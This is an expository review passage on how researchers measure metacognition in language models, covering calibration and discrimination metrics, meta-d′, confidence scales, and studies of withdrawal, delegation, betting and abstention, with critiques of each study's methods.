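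With method B, all ten answers fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is .96 and only 70 percent are right. ECE is .26, which is bad, but AUROC is 1. A threshold of .95 accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one.

Method B's fault is much easier to fix, because anyone with a set of marked answers could discover that .92 means "wrong" and relabel it. Relabelling cannot fix method A, which gives the same number to right and wrong answers. Discrimination therefore better shows whether a model has any information about its errors, while calibration shows whether a user can read the number as the probability that an answer is right. ECE also depends on the bins. If .92 and .98 were in separate bins, method B's ECE would be .29.

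### Allowing for how hard the task is

AUROC depends on how good the model is at the task, so a higher AUROC may mean only that the task was easier. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the extreme case of a person who guesses throughout a two-choice task. Half the answers are right, but only by luck, so the person couldn't tell them apart from the wrong ones by introspection.

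Psychologists deal with this by measuring task ability and confidence in the same units. In a two-choice task such as judging whether a stimulus moves left or right, ability is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is how often a person answers "right" when the motion is rightward, the false-alarm rate is how often they answer "right" when it is leftward, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The decision process in Fleming and Daw's example, which was right 84 percent of the time, has a hit rate of .84, a false-alarm rate of .16 and a d′ of about 2.

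An ideal observer's confidence would use all the evidence behind the choice. Given d′ and any bias towards one answer, signal detection theory determines how well this observer's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that the ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. The ratio meta-d′/d′, or M-ratio, measures how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. If a person with a d′ of 2 gives ratings that correspond to a meta-d′ of 1.5, the M-ratio is .75.

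A purely first-order process, whose confidence comes from the same evidence as its choice, can have an M-ratio of 1. A high ratio therefore does not show that a separate evaluation took place, but a ratio above 1 would suggest that confidence drew on evidence the choice did not use.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, found no such case. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been deleted from it. Each task used at least 10,000 sentences, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about .65 to .90. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek had on positive and negative sentences, but a lower AUROC because its d′ was lower.

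Meta-d′ suits these tasks because each has exactly two possible answers. An open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" does not. Researchers can force a fit by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two stimuli, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of confidence against correctness, and Cacioli points out that their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Cacioli had published M-ratios of this kind and has since withdrawn them, though Liu and colleagues still report them in their survey. The replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

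I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H is the entropy of the marks, and I is the information that confidence carries about them. On the ten answers above, the share is about .04 for method A and 1 for method B. The share ranged from .15 to .30 for the log-probabilities of four small open models on trivia questions.

In Cacioli's paper, the program that graded the answers often missed a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and for one model it rejected 53 percent of the answers that human judges accepted. Correcting the grading raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 43 to 56 percent, and its confidence went from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. All these measures require every answer to be graded, so a grader that rejects a confident correct answer makes the model look overconfident.

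### Kadavath's results and what followed

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that the probabilities of the early language models T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) reported much better calibration for models of up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed the options by letter, the largest models' probabilities came close to how often their answers were right, and calibration improved with size.

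The format mattered a great deal. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed accuracy and calibration, and the models chose that option too rarely. Comparing several concrete answers is easier than judging whether any of them is right. P(True) requires the harder judgment, and without examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated, with values usually near .5. With 20 examples it became reasonably well calibrated. The examples improved calibration more than AUROC, so they mainly helped the model use the scale. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as computer programs.

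Most of these models were trained only to predict text. Kadavath and colleagues also tested one trained further on human feedback, as chatbots are. It appeared badly miscalibrated, but dividing its token scores by 2.5 before converting them into probabilities largely fixed the problem. As with method B, the scores were still informative but wrongly scaled.

Verbal confidence has since become the usual measure, because many companies do not provide token probabilities. Liu and colleagues report that chatbots are largely overconfident and, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they performed. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) report that on a mix of general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 100 for 68 percent of its answers, and 79 percent of those answers were right.

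Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, and noted that such a model might learn how hard questions are in general rather than what it knows itself. The same doubt applies to any confidence report, and neither ECE nor AUROC can show which of the two a model has learned.

### How the prompt and the scale change the result

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested how much the method alone can change the results, which helps when comparing models. The test used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and a verbal confidence. Kim and Kang kept both fixed and recalculated the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. One prompt was the bare question followed by "Answer:", and another was the original request for a guess and the probability that it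 was right.

| Average over 20 combinations of model and question set | After the bare question | After the original request |
|---|---|---|
| Token confidence | .149 | .732 |
| AUROC of token confidence | .568 | .757 |
| AUROC of verbal confidence | .702 | .702 |

Verbal confidence separates correct from incorrect answers better than token confidence after the bare question, but worse after the original request. The answers are the same in both cases, and merely rescaling token confidence could not have changed its AUROC, so the prompt must have changed how token confidence ranked the answers.

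Most of the difference came from the instruction. When Kim and Kang asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, token confidence did about as well as verbal confidence. The instruction probably matters because models tend to answer a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer such as "Canberra" gets a low probability even when the model knows the fact well. A claim that one kind of confidence is better than the other is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher reports which prompt produced the token probabilities.

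Verbal confidence is also unstable. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers instead of having the models generate them, the models' stated confidence depended on how a right answer was written and barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones.

The rating scale matters as well. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up between 78 and 92 percent of each model's replies. On an unusual scale from 0 to 73, most replies were still multiples of five. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, replies stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range.

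Dai and Wang recommend a confidence scale from 0 to 20, which gave a higher meta-d′ than 0 to 100 for all the models they compared. For GPT-5.2, meta-d′ was 1.92 on the shorter scale and 1.84 on the longer one. Their M-ratios are open to Cacioli's objection because they calculate both the numerator and the denominator from confidence and correctness. The scales also differ in which reports count as "high confidence". With a cut-off of .95, only 20 counts on the shorter scale, while anything from 96 to 100 counts on the longer one. The clustering is well supported, but the advantage of the 0 to 20 scale is less certain.

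### Twenty models and a shared sense of difficulty

*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested whether a model's confidence reflects that model's own ability. The paper defines "individuated metacognition" as a capacity to assess one's own ability on each question without attempting the task, beyond what a signal common to all models would explain.

Moran and Whiting compared 20 models from seven developers, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The six benchmarks covered general knowledge (SQuAD), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contracts (LegalBench), competition mathematics (MATH), olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) and scientific programming (SciCode). For most benchmarks, they held back something useful, such as the Wikipedia passage that contains the answer, the multiple-choice options or a worked solution. They asked each model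 once per question, with randomness turned off, whether it could answer correctly without this help. The model wrote a brief explanation and then "true" or "false", and they compared this reply with its actual performance.

In a second version, they showed the model the help, told it that it had answered correctly, and asked whether it could have done so without the help. They used only the first version on LegalBench.

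An ordinary correlation would understate how far two models agree. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 percent of the questions and another answers yes to 40 percent, all of which the first also answers yes to. The models rank the questions in compatible ways and differ only in their threshold for answering yes, but the correlation between their answers is just .41. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that a continuous, normally distributed quantity lies behind each yes or no, with a separate threshold for each model, and estimates the correlation between those quantities, which is 1 in this example.

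They then applied factor analysis to the table of correlations between all the models. This breaks the variation down into independent components and shows how much each explains. If one component dominates, the models share a single ranking of questions from easy to hard and differ mainly in their thresholds. The same analysis of right and wrong answers gives a ranking by actual difficulty, and the last two columns show how well the two rankings correlate:

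| Benchmark | Largest confidence factor | Second factor | Correlation with actual difficulty | Same, disputed questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | .59 | .23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | .38 | .19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | .04 | −.03 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | .21 | .00 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | .43 | .08 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | .28 | .15 |

The evidence for one shared ranking is good for SQuAD and MMLU-Pro but weak for LegalBench, where the second factor is almost as large as the first. Moran and Whiting argue that models that nearly always answer yes or nearly always answer no inflate the second factor, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as small as five points. For mathematics and programming, they treat the factor analysis as exploratory because the data violate its assumptions.

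"Disputed" questions are those on which between 10 and 90 percent of the models answered yes and between 10 and 90 percent were right. The correlations fall sharply on these questions, so the shared ranking mostly identifies questions that nearly every model can answer or nearly every model will miss. Part of the fall would happen anyway, because removing the extremes lowers almost any correlation.

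### Pairwise calibration

Factor analysis leaves some variation unexplained, which could be noise or could reflect each model's private information about its own abilities. To find out, Moran and Whiting compared the models two at a time. If confidence reflects a model's own abilities, then on questions where Claude reports high confidence and Gemini reports low confidence, Claude should be right and Gemini wrong more often than the reverse. Pairwise calibration is the correlation, over all questions, between the two models' difference in confidence and their difference in performance. They measure it with Kendall's τ-b, which allows for ties and is 0 when there is no relation.

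The average was .037 on SQuAD, .025 on Omni-MATH and .072 on MATH. These values are small but larger than chance would produce, and they may not reflect self-knowledge. On questions of middling difficulty, a strong model will often say yes and be right where a weak model says no and is wrong, even though both judge only how hard the question looks. When Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

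They also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each confidence reply attached to that model's own result. This preserves how well each model's confidence tracks its performance but removes any difficulty the models have in common. Pairwise calibration was higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, except on MATH. A model's confidence is therefore informative mostly because of something it shares with the other models, which cancels out when two models are compared.

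All of this is consistent with the good calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found. Suppose two models each answer 50 easy and 50 hard questions. Both state a confidence of .8 on every easy question and .2 on every hard one, and both get 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones right. Each has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of .80. But the models may get entirely different hard questions right, and their confidence ratings wouldn't show which ones. Because the two sets of ratings are identical, they would help a user decide which answers to check, but not which model to ask.

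For each benchmark, Moran and Whiting also asked a representative model the confidence question 20 times. The average verdict of all the models predicted that model's success better than its own replies did in six of seven cases, and equally well in the other. Nelson and Narens similarly report that general recall rates were better predictors than an individual's feeling of knowing, though people also had some private information.

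*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports the negative result by another method. Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were right, apparently because Qwen knew more of the answers. When the models were not shown the answers, so that this knowledge helped less, they were about equally good at predicting Qwen's success, and also at predicting Llama's.

### When the forecast contains an attempt

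MATH was the exception because some of the models had been trained to reason at length before answering. Pairwise calibration on MATH came almost entirely from pairs in which only one model had this training, with a median of .129. Pairs in which both or neither had it showed no significant relation. Moran and Whiting read the explanations and found that the reasoning models often solved the problem first and then reported whether they had succeeded. They counted such cases with a program that requires at least three of five signs, which include mathematical notation, numbered steps and phrases like "which gives".

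A test does not measure forecasting if the model attempts the task before reporting whether it can do it. Similarly, a person who works out a sum before saying "yes, I can do that" has not shown that they can predict which sums they can do. Moran and Whiting exclude such cases by definition, since they are looking for self-assessment without an attempt. But in Nelson and Narens's terms, judging an attempt one has just made is still monitoring, in the form of a confidence judgment rather than a feeling of knowing. For a user who wants reliable answers, the confidence judgment may be the more useful of the two.

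Moran and Whiting take the lack of a relation between pairs of reasoning models as further evidence that these models compute instead of introspecting. This inference is hard to follow, because if two models both try a problem and one of them fails, a faithful report of the attempts should still predict which one gets it right. Perhaps the models failed too rarely, or did not detect their failures.

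### What a single yes or no leaves out

Moran and Whiting chose yes-or-no replies because models from different companies use number scales differently, and Dai and Wang's results suggest that this was a sensible precaution. But the test misses any self-knowledge that appears only in degrees of confidence. If Claude would put its chance of success at .95 and Gemini at .60, both say yes, and the pair shows no difference in confidence. A single reply also gives a slight preference the same weight as a firm one. The 20 repeated replies reduce this problem for a few models, but Moran and Whiting did not use them to compare pairs.

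The models' explanations contained information that the final verdict lacked. A simple classifier that counted features of the question and the explanation, such as hedging words and length, predicted success better than the model's repeated replies on three of the six benchmarks. On LegalBench its AUROC was .79, against .47 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from marked examples, while the model had no feedback. On LegalBench, a classifier using only features of the question reached .66.

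Withholding help such as the answer options may also exaggerate how much the models have in common. Any model can recognize that a question beginning "Which of the following" is hard to answer without the options, so agreement on such questions is little evidence of whether the models would agree on complete ones.

Finally, the design tests forecasts rather than error detection. The version that refers to an earlier answer tells the model that the answer was right, so the model has no mistake to notice. The results are therefore compatible with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma could identify some of its wrong answers once it had written them. They also leave open whether a model's activations contain information about its own abilities that its stated verdict doesn't reflect.

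## Measuring control and whether it follows monitoring

A model can rate its confidence accurately and still present every answer as fact. To measure control, an experimenter has to let the model choose whether to withdraw its answer, bet on it, ask for a hint, decline the question or pass the question to someone else. The experimenter then checks whether the model chooses the cautious option more often when it is wrong.

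### The withdraw delta

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and 20 wrong, and decides after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. The number of withdrawals alone reveals little, because a model could withdraw 20 answers at random. If its withdrawals had nothing to do with correctness, it would withdraw the same share of wrong answers as of right ones. The withdraw delta measures how far a model departs from that equality:

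Δ = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

| Policy | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Δ | Accuracy of the answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Always withdraw | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 1 − 1 = 0 | None kept |
| Withdraw a fifth at random | 4 of 20 | 16 of 80 | .20 − .20 = 0 | 80% |
| Selective | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | .60 − .10 = .50 | 90% |

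The selective and random models both withdraw 20 answers, but only the selective model's remaining answers are more accurate. If we treat "keep" as high confidence and "withdraw" as low confidence, AUROC equals (1 + Δ)/2. The selective model therefore scores .75, and the other three models score .5.

Delta also depends on how cautious the model is. In the earlier example of two confidence methods, method B gave every right answer a confidence of .98 and every wrong one .92. A model that withdraws answers below .95 would have a delta of 1. One that withdraws answers below .90 would keep every answer and have a delta of 0, although its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones just as well.

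### Twenty models and three profiles

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, which Cacioli published in April 2026, contains 524 questions in six tasks. Five tasks are multiple-choice and cover categories of made-up words, true-or-false claims, social reasoning, ambiguous passages and comparisons of numbers such as 0.000999 and 0.00100. After each answer in these tasks, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. In the sixth task, which has 72 questions, the model chose beforehand whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit.

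Cacioli gave the battery to 20 models and sorted them into three profiles:

| Profile | Rule | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | Five, including Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | DeepSeek R1 |
| Selective sensitivity | Delta of at least 15 percentage points | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |

The other six models fit none of these profiles overall. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average delta over the five tasks, at +39.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had −1.0. The correlation between accuracy and delta was slightly positive (r = .16), so the two are close to unrelated. Cacioli describes the two rankings as roughly inverted, which fits some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 (13th in accuracy, second in delta) and GLM-5 (first in accuracy, ninth in delta).

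The profile labels depend heavily on where the thresholds are set. Moving the thresholds by five points relabels nine or ten of the 20 models, and GLM-5 missed the selective group by less than half a point. The rule for blanket confidence can also mislabel an accurate model. Suppose a model gets 92 of 100 questions right, keeps all 92 correct answers and withdraws four of its eight wrong ones. It counts as blanket-confident because it keeps 96 percent of its answers, but its delta is .50, higher than any model's average in the battery.

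Something like this may have happened with two of the five models. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) reanalysed the 452 questions from the first five tasks and tested whether each model's withdrawals measurably followed correctness. They did for 15 of the 20 models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the battery had labelled blanket-confident.

Some confident mistakes were still common. Cacioli designed six questions about made-up words to mislead the models, and 17 of the 20 models answered all six wrong, keeping and betting on every answer. These questions resemble Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, where the students' control worked but relied on bad information. Six questions are too few to establish a general weakness, but the models' agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

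### A score of +93 from two wrong answers

The most extreme result in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* is Sonnet 4.6's delta of +93.0 points on the number comparisons. The task has 88 questions and Sonnet's accuracy was .977, which corresponds to 86 right answers and two wrong ones. Only one combination of withdrawals gives the published delta:

2/2 − 6/86 = 1 − .070 = .930

Sonnet therefore withdrew both of its wrong answers and six of its right ones. Its delta would have been +43.0 if it had kept one of the wrong answers, and −7.0 if it had kept both. With only two wrong answers, both withdrawn, a standard 95 percent interval for the withdrawal rate on wrong answers is about .34 to 1, so the true delta could be far lower than +93.

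If each task counts equally in the average, keeping one more wrong answer on this task would have lowered Sonnet's average from +39.4 to +29.4 and moved it from first place to fourth. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the same task, so its delta there is undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

More accurate models make fewer errors, so their errors provide less evidence about their control. Cacioli calculated how many errors a test needs to establish, at the usual confidence level, that a model keeps at least 90 percent of its wrong answers. The test needs 35 errors if the model keeps every wrong answer and 139 if it keeps 95 percent of them. Half of the 20 models made fewer than 35 errors on the five tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, but the confidence interval for its true rate extends down to .80, which is too low to establish blanket confidence. When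 Cacioli repeated the classification on random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models reliably received the same verdict.

### The model that withdrew its right answers

DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, withdrew between 91 and 99 percent of its answers on each of the five tasks and declined 71 of the 72 questions in the sixth. Yet it got every question right on four of the tasks. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* suggests that long reasoning raises enough doubt to make R1 withdraw its answers by default. But long reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking also reasons at length and kept nearly all its answers.

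R1's totals show that a delta can be uninformative. On the 452 questions, R1 made six errors and withdrew all six, but it also withdrew 422 of its 446 right answers, which gives a delta of 1 − .946, or about +.05. A user who relied on R1's choices would get only 24 answers, all of them right. Cacioli notes that six errors are too few to tell whether the withdrawals follow correctness at all. An earlier version of that analysis described R1's monitoring as inverted because the testing software had recorded its declined questions as confident wrong answers.

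R1's bets suggest another explanation. R1 withdrew 37 percent of its right answers while also betting that they were right. The next highest rate was 17 percent. A person who did this would seem to have misunderstood one of the questions. R1's withdrawals may not express doubt about its answers, in which case they measure neither monitoring nor control.

### Asking for help before answering

Nelson and Narens's framework includes decisions made before an answer as well as after it. The sixth task was meant to test these, and *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* compares how often each model answered directly with its delta on the other five tasks. The correlation was weak (r = .17), and the rank correlation was −.14. With only 20 models, the 95 percent interval for r is wide, from −.29 to +.57. Cacioli therefore puts more weight on individual models. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had high deltas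 but answered 98.6 percent of the questions directly, so Cacioli classes them as monitoring without regulating. Haiku 4.5 also had a high delta, but it asked for a hint on 13.9 percent of the questions.

A model that rarely asks for hints on easy questions may still be regulating itself well. Answering with a hint earns at most half a point, so answering directly is better whenever the chance of being right is above .5. Sonnet's score of .910 means that it got roughly nine in ten questions right, so answering directly was close to the best available policy. Even if it had known in advance which six or so questions it would miss, taking hints on them would have gained it only about three points out of 72.

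The grading overcounted errors. Cacioli later checked the free-text answers in this task and found that 83 of the 168 marked wrong were correct and differed from the key only in notation.

The two measures also differ in that delta measures how well a model chooses which answers to withdraw, while the rate of direct answers measures only how often it answers without asking for help. A proper counterpart to delta would compare how often a model seeks help on questions it would get wrong with how often it does so on questions it would get right. Identifying those questions requires a separate run in which the model has to answer everything. Until someone makes this comparison, the weak correlation is poor evidence that control before an answer and control after it are separate abilities.

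### Absent monitoring and unused monitoring

Cacioli describes blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model with no information about its errors has no reason to withdraw one answer rather than another. The same delta can arise in several ways:

| Does confidence separate right from wrong? | Do decisions follow confidence? | Expected delta |
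|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Large, if the threshold is suitable |
| Yes | No | Near zero |
| No | Yes | Near zero |
| No | No | Near zero |

Some evidence suggests that three models could monitor their accuracy even though their choices to keep or withdraw answers were uninformative. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, asked 33 models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on up to 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. The AUROC was .765 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, .745 for Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking and .769 for DeepSeek R1, so each of the three can produce a useful confidence rating.

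Three Gemma 3 models showed the reverse pattern. Their withdrawals on the battery measurably followed correctness, but their confidence ratings on the exam questions had AUROCs of only .498 to .565. Across the 20 models that took both tests, performance on one did not predict performance on the other. The tests differed in their questions as well as in how they asked them, so the comparison can't show that Gemini had a useful signal on the battery and failed to act on it. Showing that would require both measurements on the same questions.

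*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) makes this comparison with eight models. Each model first answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated its confidence without being told that a decision would follow. Later, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". On every set of questions, every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, but the difference was modest, from 3 to 26 percentage points.

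Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of .16 in AUROC over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. For the four models that answered without extended reasoning, log-probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs between .62 and .80. These models' decisions therefore follow their stated confidence fairly closely, but that confidence leaves out some of the information about correctness that their token probabilities contain.

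A gap of this kind can arise mechanically. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a threshold, its confidence will predict whether it abstains almost perfectly, even if it predicts correctness only moderately. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that log-probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC .64) but not correctness (median AUROC .49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer, whether or not the answer is right.

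It is plausible that the rating measures commitment to an answer, but a faulty estimate of correctness could produce the same pattern if its errors affect both the rating and the decision. A person who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give a high rating and also volunteer the answer. Both follow from a mistaken belief, which would be an odd reason to call the rating a measure of commitment. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations or show whether the same internal signal causes the rating and the decision.

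### Delegating to a teammate

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tests metacognition through models' choices rather than confidence ratings. The approach comes from research on animals, which can't report their confidence but can opt out of a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model sees 50 earlier questions with a record of which ones a simulated teammate got right. It then either answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible.

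The best policy is to answer when the model's own chance of being right is higher than the teammate's. If both get 60 percent right, delegating at random leaves the team at 60 percent. A model that could identify every question it would miss would answer 60 out of 100 itself and delegate the other 40. The teammate would get 24 of those right, bringing the team's score to 84 percent. Delegating needlessly can lower the team's score, whereas withdrawing an answer in Cacioli's battery carries no penalty.

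Ackerman tested 17 models on graduate-level science questions and obscure factual ones, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. The models had answered the same questions beforehand, so Ackerman could check whether they delegated those they had answered incorrectly. Because models might merely recognise questions that look hard, Ackerman controlled for topic, question length and similar features. For models that provide token probabilities, Ackerman also controlled for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. These controls address much the same problem as Moran and Whiting's shared ranking of difficulty, although no list of controls can be complete.

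After these controls, many models still tended to answer the questions they had previously got right, but the correlation never exceeded .3. Past correctness is a rough guide to a model's confidence, since a model can be unsure and still answer correctly. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of the earlier answer probabilities, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across the options. The correlation between entropy and delegation reached nearly .5 in the best model. This is consistent with a moderately useful signal that influences decisions without determining them.

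Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team ever scored higher than the stronger partner would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its stronger member. Nearly all the models would have done better by always answering when they were the stronger partner and always delegating when they were the weaker one, a strategy that requires no knowledge of individual questions.

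Several factors complicated the results. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate, but some rarely delegated even to one with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models leaned towards answering in almost every test. Models also relied on misleading features of the questions. For example, several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at such questions. When models did answer, nearly 30 percent of their answers differed from those they had given before, so their earlier answers didn't reliably show what they would have said in the game.

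The models' explanations of their choices did little to resolve this. Claude Opus 4.1 said its earlier score was 22 percent when explaining its choice on one question and 64 percent when explaining another, although the game had never told it the score. The figures it gave tended to fit the decision it was about to make.

In the multiple-choice game, the model may delegate without judging its confidence. The answer options compete with the option to delegate for the same next token, so "delegate" may be the most likely token simply because no answer has a high probability. Ackerman ran a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. The correlation with entropy became weaker but generally remained, so the competition between tokens explains at most part of the result.

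### Changing an answer the model cannot see

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. Sometimes the earlier answer was actually correct. To comply reliably, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then choose something else. The game tests whether a model can change its output on demand. It doesn't require the model to detect an error, because the experimenter has already said the answer was wrong.

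Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version, in which the message said that the response had been lost in transmission. The score is the increase over this baseline as a share of the largest possible increase:

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20 percent of its answers after the neutral message and 50 percent in the game, it scores .30/.80, or .375. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as they should have.

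A model could raise its score without predicting its own answer by choosing at random, picking an implausible option or making its choices noisier. Random choice would give chance accuracy on the questions the model had missed, but the models that changed their answers more than the baseline scored above chance. A preference for implausible options would not favour the model's previous second choice, yet most models switched to that option more often than chance. Noisier choices would spread the answer probabilities more widely, which happened in several models. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed all the checks on both sets of questions.

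Ackerman takes this as evidence of self-modelling, and in a minimal sense it is, because the model's behaviour depends on which answer it was inclined to give. But the same behaviour could arise if the instruction simply lowers the score of the highest-scoring option, so that the second choice often wins. The model would then be controlling its output without evaluating whether that output is correct.

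The models that did well in the second-chance game were not the ones that did well at delegating. The two games may draw on different abilities, perhaps because delegating requires an estimate of the chance of being right, while a second chance requires only the likely answer.

### Betting and thinking for longer

Few of these experiments include people, so it's hard to know what a good score would be. *MetaLoop*, by Petrova, Burden and Wynne, gave the same seven tasks to 12 models and 460 people. The tasks cover monitoring uncertainty, acting on it and learning from feedback. The benchmark comes from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability, and accurate models routinely approved their own errors. Most models gave usable confidence ratings, but only one combined good calibration with rational betting. People were clearly better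 than the models only at noticing when a question needed clarification.

People also failed to turn confidence into suitable bets, but they did so because they were loss-averse (a loss mattered more to them than an equal gain), whereas the models were overconfident. For example, a bet that wins or loses one point gains points on average when the chance of being right is above .5. A person who gives losses double weight will accept it only when that chance is above two-thirds, and so will refuse a good bet at .6. A model that puts its chance at .9 when it is really .4 will accept the bet even though it loses points on average.

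The person's error may be one of control, if their confidence is accurate but their threshold is too high. The model's error is one of monitoring, because its bet is reasonable given its stated confidence. A bet is evidence of a gap between monitoring and control only if it is irrational by the model's own estimate. Petrova and colleagues report in *MetaLoop* that some models were well calibrated and still bet badly, which is more convincing evidence of such a gap.

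Control can also mean putting in extra effort. Cao and colleagues asked nine models to rate their confidence before and after solving 100 problems and compared the ratings with the length of the models' reasoning. They grouped each model's problems by confidence into the lowest 30, middle 40 and highest 30. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, more clearly for the rating given after the answer. Reasoning length followed no common pattern across models. Anthropic's models often wrote less on problems they were confident about, while several open models wrote more.

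Cao and colleagues conclude that models know when they know but do not act on it, though the comparison of reasoning lengths supports a narrower conclusion. A rating that a model gives after solving a problem can't have guided its reasoning, so only a rating given before solving it is a fair test of control. Anthropic's models often reasoned longer on problems they had rated as doubtful in advance. This is consistent with control, but it would also happen if harder problems simply take more steps.

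Low confidence may not always call for more work, either. A student with an hour left in an exam does best to spend it on problems that are hard but solvable and skip those that look hopeless, so the most effort might go to problems of middling confidence. The models had no limit on their reasoning and no reward for using less of it, so there was no best allocation to compare theirs with. Still, the nine models clearly share no general tendency to reason for longer when they are unsure.

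### What a test of control needs

A test can identify the best decision only if each outcome has a known value. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost λ points. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as for Koriat and Goldsmith's students. With a penalty of 100 points, the threshold is .99.

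Unlike the students, the models hardly reacted to the stakes. Their confidence and rate of abstention changed little across penalties from 0.1 to 100, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. This is better evidence of a control failure than a low delta is, because the models' behaviour stayed nearly the same when the right amount of caution changed.

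Wang and colleagues then externally applied the best threshold to the models' stated confidence. On a very difficult set of expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −.688 to −.004 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. They take the improvement as a sign that the models had useful confidence signals and failed to use them. But all ten scores remained negative, and a program that abstained on every question would have scored 0. Most of the gain could have come from answering less often, even if the confidence ratings were uninformative.

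Any score for control should therefore appear next to the scores for always answering and always abstaining. If a model doesn't beat both, the test hasn't shown that it chooses well which questions to answer. The same check is useful in the Delegate Game, where the baseline is the stronger partner's score.

The payoffs also have to matter in some way. Koriat and Goldsmith's students took home the shekels they won, but points in a prompt have no consequences for a model after the test. Researchers can use points to test whether a model follows instructions about stakes, which is useful to know if the system has to work under such instructions. Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw question had no stakes, so there was no penalty when DeepSeek R1 withdrew a right answer. Its policy was useless to a reader but didn't break any rule of the test.

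The test also needs a measure of confidence separate from the decision, as in Kumaran's experiment. Using log-probabilities as well as stated confidence is sensible, because the stated rating may reflect how readily the model commits to the answer.

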